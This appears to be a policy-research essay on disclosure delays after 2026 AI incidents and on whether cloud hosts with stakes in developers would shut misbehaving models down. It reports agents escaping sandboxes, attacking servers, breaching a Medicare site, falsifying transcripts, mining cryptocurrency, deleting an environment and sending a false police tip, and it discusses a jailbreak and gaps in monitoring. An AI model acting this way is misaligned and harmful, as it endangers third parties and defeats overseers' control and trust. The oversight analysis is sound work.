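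The investigators also had trouble with the amount of data. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They had no access to the research model behind most of the activity. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to it either.

OpenAI gave the researchers more access when they asked. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much fuller set of transcripts, which changed their understanding of the attack. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, but the researchers said that, except where they noted it, no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions. Platformer notes that OpenAI gave them access voluntarily and wasn't required to publish so much detail.

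### A fast alert and a slow shutdown

OpenAI paused training for about two weeks after the July attack and announced better monitoring in August. On 20 September, another agent got out of a training sandbox and sent questions to a public chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query. A staff member acknowledged it three minutes later.

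The training run should then have stopped automatically, but staff had to end it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Detection had improved from days to minutes, so most of the remaining delay was between a person seeing the alert and somebody stopping the run. That delay was about a fifth of the time the agents had needed in July to spread through Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI published a report five days later, said it would not resume training that model, and stopped using its most capable models until it had made its systems safer. This was its second such pause in less than three months, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026). The pauses are evidence that OpenAI does not always put its development schedule first. Kahn also reports that the research firm Transluce had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency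 exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to questions about this, so its report on the chatbot case may not cover everything that happened that weekend.

### A wiki that outsiders discovered

Besides the message board inside OpenAI, the company's agents also wrote to DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German website for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts there. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

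Fortune (2026) reports that the agents used the site for roughly two months. According to Willison's timeline, a human moderator noticed the posts on 2 June, and the posts stopped on 22 June. The public learned of them only when the researchers published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

OpenAI said it had treated the case as "research misalignment" rather than as a conventional security incident, according to The Rundown AI's *Earlier OpenAI agent swarm raises fresh safety and disclosure questions*. The company disputed that its agents had hacked the site and promised to publish rules for disclosing such cases. Companies have established procedures for disclosing security breaches, but had few for an AI model that writes thousands of messages on someone else's website. By classifying the case as research misalignment,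 OpenAI could leave it out of the breach procedures without anyone deciding to hide it.

It's still unclear when OpenAI found out about the wiki. The Next Web points out that if OpenAI's staff already knew about it when they investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had a very similar case to learn from. If they knew by late June, the responders who found the internal message board on 27 June could have recognised that agents had done this before.

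### The Australian Medicare breach

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information.

OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach while reviewing billions of training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack. Documents released by the Australian government show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, but OpenAI did not write to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

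The notice was a five-paragraph email to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Agency staff first read it almost 36 hours later and did not confirm the flaw until 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) cites a Guardian report that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month, and that Altman did not mention the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September, 97 days after it happened.

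The email came 84 days after the breach. OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach for about 55 of those days, but it did for the other 29. It said it waited those 29 days because it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agency a detailed account. It has since accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, and in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it apologised for its response as well as for the breach. Hugging Face had shown in July that a company could give notice within days and correct the details later.

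Albanese criticised the delay but later said OpenAI had been very constructive and open since the breach became public, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). The Australian government also had delays, so faster disclosure by a developer or host may not help much if the receiving agency has nobody ready to act.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

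Anthropic's best-documented case was smaller. On 18 July, the company was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. Claude filled in the form, falsely claiming to have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

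The Philadelphia police system marked a false homicide tip from Anthropic's Claude model as spam, so nobody investigated it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. The error was therefore partly in the instructions.

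Anthropic published the case of the fake murder tip on 9 October, along with several others in which Claude had exploited flaws on outside servers or worked around restrictions. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. The police criticised the company for taking two months to report the tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). It is unclear how much of that time passed before Anthropic learned of the tip.

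### The delays compared

The times in the table run from the start of the unauthorised activity, except for the wiki, where they run from the day the moderator noticed. For Hugging Face, they run from the break-in on 11 July.

| Case | First to notice | Developer knew after | Told those affected after | Public knew after | Activity stopped after | Host of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
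| Hugging Face | The victim | 9 days | 9 days | 5 days (from Hugging Face); 10 days (from OpenAI) | 2 days at Hugging Face; 9 days for the test at OpenAI | Unconfirmed, possibly Microsoft |
| September escape | OpenAI | 12 minutes | Unclear | 5 days | About 2 hours 40 minutes | Unconfirmed |
| German wiki | A site moderator | Unclear | Unclear | 94 days (from outside researchers) | 20 days | Unconfirmed |
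| Medicare | OpenAI | About 55 days | 84 days | 97 days (from the prime minister) | No continuing access found | Unconfirmed |
| Police tip | Police, as spam | Up to about 2 months | About 2 months | 83 days | Single submission | Unconfirmed |

OpenAI told the public quickly in two cases, the Hugging Face attack and the September escape. In July, Hugging Face had already announced the attack and had found OpenAI's server name in its records, so OpenAI probably couldn't have hidden its role. In September, the Australian government, the press and independent researchers were watching OpenAI closely. It was slowest to disclose the wiki and Medicare cases, when outsiders had little reason to suspect anything. The study of corporate cyberattacks found a similar pattern.

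Five cases are too few to establish such a pattern, and OpenAI has also volunteered cases that nobody had exposed. Kahn counts dozens of further incidents that OpenAI has acknowledged since July. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described incidents in which its models went beyond their intended boundaries during tests by two outside partners, who identified the problem. It had also paused an internal model to build new safeguards and explained why in detail. Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, approved of this but argued that the model's behaviour was evidence of a serious alignment failure.

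These disclosures make the two developers look worse than companies that published nothing, which would not appear in the table. Using the table to rank companies would penalise the ones that were open.

### Did any host raise the alarm?

OpenAI says it discovered the July attack through its own monitoring tool and the exchange with Hugging Face. It doesn't mention a warning from a cloud company. That is weak evidence that none came, since OpenAI was describing its own response and had no particular reason to record what its cloud providers did.

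It is not certain who hosted the agents. According to Willison's timeline, which is based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, the agents obtained credentials for Azure Key Vault, a Microsoft service for storing passwords and keys. At least part of the environment may therefore have run on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft owned about a quarter of OpenAI, so if it did, this would be a real example of an investor hosting a misbehaving model.

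But Microsoft might have seen nothing unusual. On 19 July, the agents created new connections between OpenAI's cloud environment and the internet, which a cloud provider would normally log. But they used valid credentials, and engineers at a large customer make similar changes all the time. The messages and attack plans passed through software that OpenAI ran. If Microsoft said nothing, it may have been lenient, or it may have seen too little, since any host has a limited view of a cluster it rents out.

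Modal, a smaller cloud company, hosted a customer's application that the agents used as a base for attacking Hugging Face. Modal's technology chief confirmed the access on 28 July, a week after OpenAI had gone public, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Modal said that its own platform was never compromised. It is unclear from the confirmation whether Modal noticed anything on 12 July, when the agents were working in the customer's part of its system. To Modal, they may have looked like a customer's program using machines that the customer had paid for.

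Agents also stored stolen credentials and attack files in an account at another company, which OpenAI's report calls Organization 1. OpenAI found that account by analysing files from the attack.

Hugging Face behaved most like a good host. OpenAI's agents ran their own commands on its servers for two days, and Hugging Face found them, shut them out and warned the public within five days. It could see everything on those servers and was defending itself, so it had both the evidence and the motive that a compute provider may lack. OpenAI was one of its customers, but that could not have influenced its decision, because Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents they were. A compute provider that stopped a model on a rented cluster would know which customer the decision would upset.

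### Why the delays were so long

Confusion explains much of the delay in detection. Different people at OpenAI saw parts of the problem in May, June and early July, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not connect them. When OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe, it almost certainly did not know that its own agents were the attackers. Police in Philadelphia and officials in Canberra were also slow to understand what they had received.

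Missing records are a less convincing explanation. OpenAI had the transcripts, the message board and the records of billions of runs, but nobody had read them at the time. It found the Medicare breach by going back through them. The later investigation did go more slowly because some transcripts were incomplete, their individual actions had no timestamps, and agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

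Legal caution may explain some of the delay in disclosure. Outside lawyers, assisted by the security firm CrowdStrike, took part in OpenAI's response. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the attack at a press event on 23 July by saying that the company was still investigating. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement, so careful wording was sensible. But OpenAI still admitted responsibility within a day in July, which makes the 29-day wait over Medicare harder to excuse.

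Commercial motives are harder to measure because a company afraid of bad publicity and a company afraid of being wrong would both wait for a complete account. After the wiki case, Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether OpenAI had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering questions from the European Union. No public document settles the question. The best evidence against a purely commercial explanation is that OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models, which must have been expensive, and locked away the research model that led the July attack.

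Confusion and unread records probably explain most of the delay before the developers knew. Caution and self-interest are more plausible explanations for the silence afterwards, especially about the wiki. But it isn't known when OpenAI learned of the wiki, so nobody can say how long that silence was deliberate.

These cases were also fairly easy financially. OpenAI could stop the July attack or the September run without withdrawing ChatGPT, and Anthropic could cut off internet access for its tests without taking Claude away from paying customers. A compute provider asked to shut down a widely used model would have far more to lose, and it would usually have less evidence than OpenAI had on 27 June, when the responders decided to let the run continue.

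## How have compute providers acted when safety or candour would cost them?

In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a weakness in Claude Fable 5, a new model that Amazon resold and whose maker, Anthropic, it partly owned. Amazon told Anthropic and then the US government, and within about a day the model was offline worldwide. This is the best public evidence that a compute provider will sometimes report a problem with a model despite having a stake worth many billions of dollars in its developer. Other cases from 2022 to 2026 are less reassuring, particularly those in which the provider had to admit a fault in its own product.

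### Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable has extra safeguards against dangerous hacking requests. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past such safeguards.

Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

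At 1 p.m. the next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The government issued a formal order at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to bar all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut everyone off by about 10 p.m.

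A lasting ban on Anthropic's best models could have wiped out much of the gain Amazon reported that quarter on its Anthropic investments. Amazon's results included $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mainly from those investments, according to Fortune (2026). It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, GeekWire reported at the time, and Anthropic had already filed to list its shares.

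It is less clear how freely Amazon chose to speak up. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, staying silent would have meant withholding a known problem from a government that is also a large customer. At least five other companies called officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning, so Amazon's silence might not have protected Anthropic for long. Amazon said only that governments often consult it about security risks and that it does not share the details.

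Jassy took the finding to people who could shut the model down, when relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. A host that cared only about its financial stake would have told only Anthropic. Amazon did keep to private channels, though, and a financial stake gives a host a reason to handle a problem privately. Jassy also may not have expected the government to respond so harshly.

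Amazon may have raised a false alarm. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code that exploited one of the flaws, but every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, told Axios after Anthropic shared Amazon's report with her that the researchers had asked the kind of questions software defenders normally ask. Administration officials disagreed, and one source close to their thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness".

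If Anthropic is right, this case shows that compute providers that invest in a developer are not always too lenient with it. Amazon also sells its own Nova models and owns part of OpenAI, so it had some interest in seeing a rival product withdrawn. But no public evidence suggests that this motivated Amazon, and Jassy's complaint covered all the leading developers, which by then included two that Amazon had invested in.

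The weakness was also easier to report than a rogue AI would be. Developers expect people to find jailbreaks, and when Anthropic launched Fable, it warned that people would find them. A host would have to report something far worse if it found Claude copying itself to other companies' servers.

### Who switched Fable off?

Amazon reported the jailbreak its researchers had found in Fable, but apparently left Fable running until Anthropic asked it to stop. Amazon posted a cloud status notice at 9:26 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, more than a day after the researchers found the jailbreak. In the notice, copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), Amazon attributed the withdrawal to Anthropic's request that AWS revoke access for all users in all regions.

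AWS's standard terms let it suspend a service that poses a security risk, though its contract with Anthropic may be stricter. Amazon may have thought the jailbreak too minor to justify a suspension, or seen little point in blocking Fable on Bedrock while Anthropic and other clouds still offered it. It may also have preferred to leave the decision to somebody else. That is a reasonable way to handle a conflict of interest, but it works only if an authority can decide quickly. In this case, the authority gave Anthropic few details and had no agreed standard for judging a jailbreak.

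AWS and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub acted quickly once the directive arrived. AWS posted its notice about four hours after Anthropic received the directive. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable in its coding assistant the same day, citing Anthropic's announcement, and kept Anthropic's other models available. Google Cloud also stopped offering Fable, but it is unclear how quickly. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed that Bedrock customers could use Fable again on 1 July.

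The episode shows that hosts can withdraw a widely used model within hours when the government orders it and the developer cooperates, but it is weak evidence of what they would do if the developer refused. The withdrawal was also technically simple, because a cloud company only has to reject requests for a named product. By contrast, OpenAI needed nine days in July to find and stop every version of its research models.

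Anthropic has since started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much new ability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to discover. A shared scale would make it harder for a host to exaggerate or play down a finding. But all three named hosts own shares in Anthropic, so they would help set the standard for a company whose value affects their own.

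### The Pentagon's attempt to exclude Anthropic

The same three companies had already faced pressure to drop Anthropic over a contract dispute that had little to do with a dangerous model. Anthropic wanted its contract with the Pentagon to rule out using Claude for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. He suggested at first that no company doing business with the military could deal with Anthropic at all.

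The formal notice, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, was narrower. Within two days, Microsoft, Google and Amazon had said they would keep offering Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to QOSHE's *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026). Microsoft said its lawyers had studied the designation and concluded that this was allowed.

*Amazon transitions defense workloads, keeps Claude for others* (Lamba, 2026) reported that Amazon helped its defence customers replace Claude with other models on its own cloud. Amazon could therefore obey the order and keep those customers' business. This supports the view that a host loses little rent by dropping one model when it has others to sell. It also suggests that a cloud company with many models could afford to be stricter than one that depends on a single developer.

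Microsoft went further and backed Anthropic in court, asking a federal judge on 10 March to suspend the designation temporarily for existing contracts (Microsoft, 2026). It disclosed at the start that it had its own interest in the case, because it had built Anthropic's technology into products it sold to the military. The Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude but had given its contractors no time. Microsoft warned that contractors would immediately have to redesign products, renegotiate contracts and pay the legal costs, which could disrupt military operations.

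Microsoft also supported the substance of Anthropic's position, arguing that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or be able to start a war on its own. Anthropic was the more cautious party in this dispute, so the hosts did not fail on safety by standing by it. All three hosts also complied with the part of the order that clearly applied to them.

But in the brief, Microsoft explains why a company would resist removing a model quickly. Microsoft then owned only around 1% of Anthropic, so its products' dependence on Claude probably mattered more than its shares. It would face the same costs if it had to remove Claude for misbehaving, and it could make the same arguments about customers who rely on the model. Even if sincere, those arguments could delay a necessary shutdown.

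### Microsoft's offer to OpenAI's staff

An investor can also weaken the people inside a developer who have the authority to stop a model. On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no vote on the board, but it offered to hire Altman, his colleague Greg Brockman and any other OpenAI employees who wanted to leave. The American Bazaar reported that Microsoft had finished the legal work for a new subsidiary within 24 hours. Altman returned to OpenAI within days, and three of the four board members who had voted to dismiss him resigned.

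Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, explained the offer when he testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he had not known about the dismissal in advance and had wanted to reassure customers that their services would continue. He said he had also wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, and that "We wanted to hang on to the band," according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

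Helen Toner, a board member who had voted to dismiss Altman, testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us". According to California Insider, she explained that it made the employees' threat to leave together much more credible, which gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. Nadella also acknowledged messages in which he vetoed some proposed board members and approved others.

The board had said that Altman was not consistently candid with it. It did not say that it was trying to stop a dangerous model, so the episode did not test whether Microsoft would allow a shutdown. Nadella's reasons were ordinary for an investor with $13 billion at stake, and many employees might have left even without his offer.

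Still, the OpenAI crisis makes it less reassuring that minority shareholders cannot overrule a developer's board. To halt a profitable model, a board needs engineers who will carry out the decision and a company that can survive it. If the main investor offers every engineer a job and already has the right to use the company's technology, the board may be unable to enforce its decision, even though it keeps its legal authority. OpenAI now has more investors and can use other cloud providers, so Microsoft would probably have less influence in a similar crisis today.

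### Testing GPT-4 in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021, which was supposed to review powerful models before their first release or before either company built them into a product. In a statement for Britain's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described the board as a comprehensive safety review that it had created well before any law required one.

But Microsoft had already tested GPT-4 on the public without the safety board's approval. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Microsoft had quietly tried the model on Bing users in India in 2022, against OpenAI's advice, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. When the main claim surfaced two years earlier, Microsoft first denied to The New York Times that the Indian tests had used an OpenAI model, then confirmed that Bing had run a small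 test with an early version of GPT-4 and that the safety board had not reviewed it beforehand.

By late November 2022, some of the Indian users were describing the chatbot's odd behaviour on Microsoft's question forum, Futurism reported. Microsoft launched the chatbot in Western countries more than two months later, and it soon became notorious for hostile and erratic replies. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not disclosing at first that it had tested the chatbot in India or what it had learned there.

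Nobody has shown that the test caused serious harm, and the model was far weaker than those of 2026. The case is still important because the developer reportedly urged caution while Microsoft, its host and investor, went ahead, whereas people generally expect the host to restrain an eager developer. Microsoft had a strong commercial reason to hurry because it wanted to challenge Google in search.

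### Admitting their own failures

Providers have been slow to correct the record when they were at fault. In 2023, hackers backed by the Chinese state broke into Microsoft's email service. Fortune (2024) reported that they reached the accounts of more than 500 people at 22 organisations and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department.

On 6 September 2023, Microsoft published a blog post about what it believed was the root cause of that year's Exchange hack. In November, it admitted to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major cyberattacks, that the post was inaccurate. Microsoft corrected the post about four months later, on 12 March 2024, after the panel had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so, according to the panel's findings reproduced in *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (Schneier, 2024).

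Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the panel's report. The attack did not involve an AI model, but Microsoft held the evidence and customers had to rely on its account, as they would if a model misbehaved on Azure. An outside body with access to the evidence eventually got Microsoft to correct the statement.

Amazon's dispute over its coding agent, Kiro, is harder to judge. In mid-December 2025, an AWS system customers used to track costs was down for 13 hours. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported in February, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". One senior AWS employee also described a second outage involving an AI agent and called both "small but entirely foreseeable".

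Amazon published a rebuttal that acknowledged a limited disruption to one service in one region but blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", as quoted in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. It called the claim that a second incident had affected AWS "entirely false", according to The Stack.

The two accounts of the December outage may both be true. An engineer may have given Kiro more access than it should have had, and Kiro may then have used that access to delete something it was supposed to repair. Giving an agent too much access is a human error, but an agent that deletes a working system without being asked is also misbehaving. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so it benefits commercially if those customers blame the engineer. OpenAI made a similar choice about how to classify an incident when it called its agents'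 takeover of a German wiki "research misalignment".

xAI was slower to restrict a harmful feature that was in plain view. Around the start of 2026, users of X, the social network that xAI owns, were asking its Grok model to undress people in photographs, and Grok was producing sexualised images of women and some children. X answered that anyone who asked for illegal content would face the same penalties as someone who uploaded it. It limited image generation on X to paying subscribers on 9 January, and about five days later it said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and Britain's regulator had opened an investigation.

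xAI ran Grok on its own machines and could see its public output, so lack of evidence or authority cannot explain the delay. Grok was following users' instructions, which makes this a failure of safeguards rather than a rogue AI. But xAI could have turned the feature off on the first day, and it chose to restrict it in stages.

An earlier case at the Chinese company Alibaba turned out better. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from servers where researchers linked to the company were training an agent called ROME. The researchers first took it for an ordinary security problem, then traced it to the agent. ROME had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used some of its chips to mine cryptocurrency, which nobody had asked it to do. The researchers reported the incident in their own technical paper.

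Alibaba's cloud security caught a misbehaving model that belonged to the same group of companies. It noticed the side effects of the model's behaviour and didn't have to read what the model wrote. But the model was still in training and earned no money, so the cloud team and the researchers gave up little by reporting it.

### Small customers and part-owned developers

Hosts have been more willing to cut off customers they do not own. In May 2025, Microsoft said a review had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. In August, The Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft ordered a second review, and on 25 September Smith announced that the company had disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services the unit used.

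Smith said the reviewers had found support for parts of the reporting in Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, without reading any of the customer's content. A host that wants to investigate a customer can therefore learn quite a lot from the limited information it has about a rented service. But Microsoft acted only after journalists had exposed the problem and its own employees had protested, and it took seven weeks.

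Microsoft has also publicised the misuse of a partner's product. In November 2025, its security staff published an analysis of SesameOp, malware that received its instructions through an OpenAI service so that the traffic would look legitimate. Microsoft had shared its findings with OpenAI, which disabled the attackers' account. The disclosure was useful, but Microsoft gave up very little by making it. The attackers had misused a normal feature, so Microsoft did not have to report a fault in OpenAI's models, and the account was presumably worth almost nothing to either company.

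The table compares these cases with the two in which a host was dealing with a developer it partly owned.

| Case | Host's stake in the other party | What the host did itself | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli military unit, 2025 | None | Disabled some services | Press reports |
| SesameOp malware, 2025 | About a quarter of OpenAI | Published an analysis after telling OpenAI | Its own investigation |
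| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Large shareholder in Anthropic | Told Anthropic and the government; blocked the model when Anthropic asked | Its own tests, possibly at the government's request |
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Largest investor | Offered jobs to the dismissed chief executive and staff | The board's decision |

In the public cases, no host has switched off a part-owned developer's model on its own initiative. That may be favouritism, but there are other explanations. A developer as large as Anthropic has a responsive security team, so its host can ask for a fix before considering a suspension. Shutting off Claude would also harm far more innocent customers than closing a hacker's account would. And hosts may never have had enough evidence of a serious danger, since they see little of what runs on a rented cluster.

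These cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of ownership. A fair comparison would need a small developer and a part-owned one whose models misbehaved in the same way on the same cloud, and no such pair is publicly known.

### What providers promise about stopping models

Microsoft has made some of the clearest statements about keeping AI under human control. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. THE Journal reported that Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training and that a revised version would guide development from 2027.

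In October, Nadella argued that companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised. According to The Next Web, he argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop the model mid-task.

Both statements address whether a model will obey an order to stop. The draft code covers only Microsoft's own models. Nadella's principle is broader, but it leaves open who the authorised person is when OpenAI trains the model, Microsoft runs it and a hospital uses it. For copies of OpenAI's models that Microsoft runs under licence, that person could be a Microsoft employee whose division gets most of its income from those copies.

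## How much does the conflict reduce a provider's worth as a defender?

Microsoft might hesitate to switch off an OpenAI model that earns it billions of dollars, but it would have no such reason to protect a stolen model running on a hacked Azure account. The optimistic argument that lawful companies own most of the world's compute and can use it against a rogue AI is therefore weaker when the rogue AI is a model the provider owns or profits from.

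Few authors have argued about this directly. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim suggested in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that large technology companies could also monitor the AI work they do on their own machines, but left the idea to further research. People who doubt the optimistic argument mostly give reasons that would apply even if no host owned a share in any developer. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that well-behaved AIs would often fail to stop uncontrolled ones, partly because attack can be easier than defence and people may not trust the good AIs enough. Open Forum's *Balance of terror* criticises "a wild gamble that the good guys will overwhelm the bad guys", and points out that Mark Zuckerberg exempted biological threats from his own balance-of-power strategy.

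### The host's own model, or one it part-owns

A stake in a developer reduces a host's worth as a defender most when that developer's model is the one misbehaving. Suppose, as a guess, that a host with no stake would act on a good warning within a day 90% of the time, and a host with a stake 60% of the time. The host with a stake would then be two-thirds as reliable as the other, so the defenders' total should include only two-thirds of its compute.

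Google held about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Microsoft held roughly 17%, Amazon 13%, Meta 11% and Oracle 5%. The table applies the discount to the five companies' combined 71%.

| Misbehaving model | Hyperscalers with a stake | Their share of world compute | All five hyperscalers' share after the discount |
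|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | 55% | 53% |
| GPT | Amazon, Microsoft | 30% | 61% |
| Gemini | Google | 25% | 63% |
| One in which none of them has a stake | None | 0% | 71% |

By this measure, the conflict does limited harm. Even when defending against Claude, the five companies would count for more than half of the world's compute.

But the measure understates the loss, because only the hosts that run a model can switch it off. Gemini runs mostly on Google's own machines, so it makes little difference whether Meta or Oracle would be willing to act. Gemini has the smallest discount of the three models named in the table, yet the chance that its main host stops it falls from 90% to 60%, and no other company can stop it instead.

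Not all of that compute is available for defence, either. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the AI labs of Meta and SpaceX together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, around 30% of the world total. Much of the rest was doing other work, such as choosing advertisements or serving cloud customers. To outmatch a rogue AI, a host would have to divert machines from paying work, which would cost it money no matter who built the AI.

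The conflict weakens once a model has escaped. A copy of Claude running on stolen servers would earn Anthropic nothing and could embarrass it badly. Amazon, as an investor in Anthropic, would therefore want the copy removed, though it might still prefer to do so quietly. Its stake does the most harm earlier, when the model is misbehaving but customers are still paying for it, which is also when a shutdown is most likely to work.

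### A rival's model

A host that sells its own AI may gain customers when a competitor's model goes offline. In the shutdown formula, those gains offset the lost rent. If they exceed the rent, the host would profit from shutting down the competitor's model even without evidence of a problem. The danger here is therefore that the host shuts down a model when nothing is wrong, or that the shutdown is out of proportion to the problem.

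SpaceX's deal with Anthropic suggests that rent can limit this temptation, because a host that earns more from its rival's model than from its own has little to gain by inventing a danger. When the companies announced the deal, the analyst Antoine Chkaiban told Roytburg that it would bring SpaceX $3 billion to $4 billion a year, while SpaceX's own Grok was earning less than $1 billion. Chkaiban did not expect Musk to want billions of dollars' worth of chips sitting idle. SpaceX was also about to list its shares and wanted investors to see it as a serious cloud company. Musk has also promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp" if he takes the machines back, according to The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*.

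The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows the harm an overreaction can do, whether or not rivalry had anything to do with it. If Anthropic's account is right, a minor weakness kept the model offline for nearly three weeks. Hundreds of millions of people had access to it, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Nolan reported that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using it. Some of the harm outlasted the withdrawal, because Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

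The names of the other companies that called officials about Fable are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether any were competitors.

False alarms also make later problems harder to find, because a developer that expects its host to use an incident against it will tell the host as little as it can. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, similarly worried that the government's order could discourage AI labs from being open with officials.

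Still, a provider that competes with the developer has a reason to look hard for faults that a part-owner might prefer not to find. Its warnings are therefore useful, as long as somebody else decides whether they justify a shutdown.

### A stolen or openly released model

The conflict barely reduces a provider's worth as a defender when none of the companies it has invested in would lose money from a shutdown. The provider loses a little rent from whoever is running the model, and it may prefer not to keep a customer who pays with a stolen card.

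Amazon's good intentions would not help if a stolen model ran on someone else's hardware. The five hyperscalers own 71% of AI compute and Chinese companies own just over 5%, which leaves nearly a quarter with smaller cloud companies and other owners. Someone running a stolen model would probably prefer a small provider that does little to check its customers.

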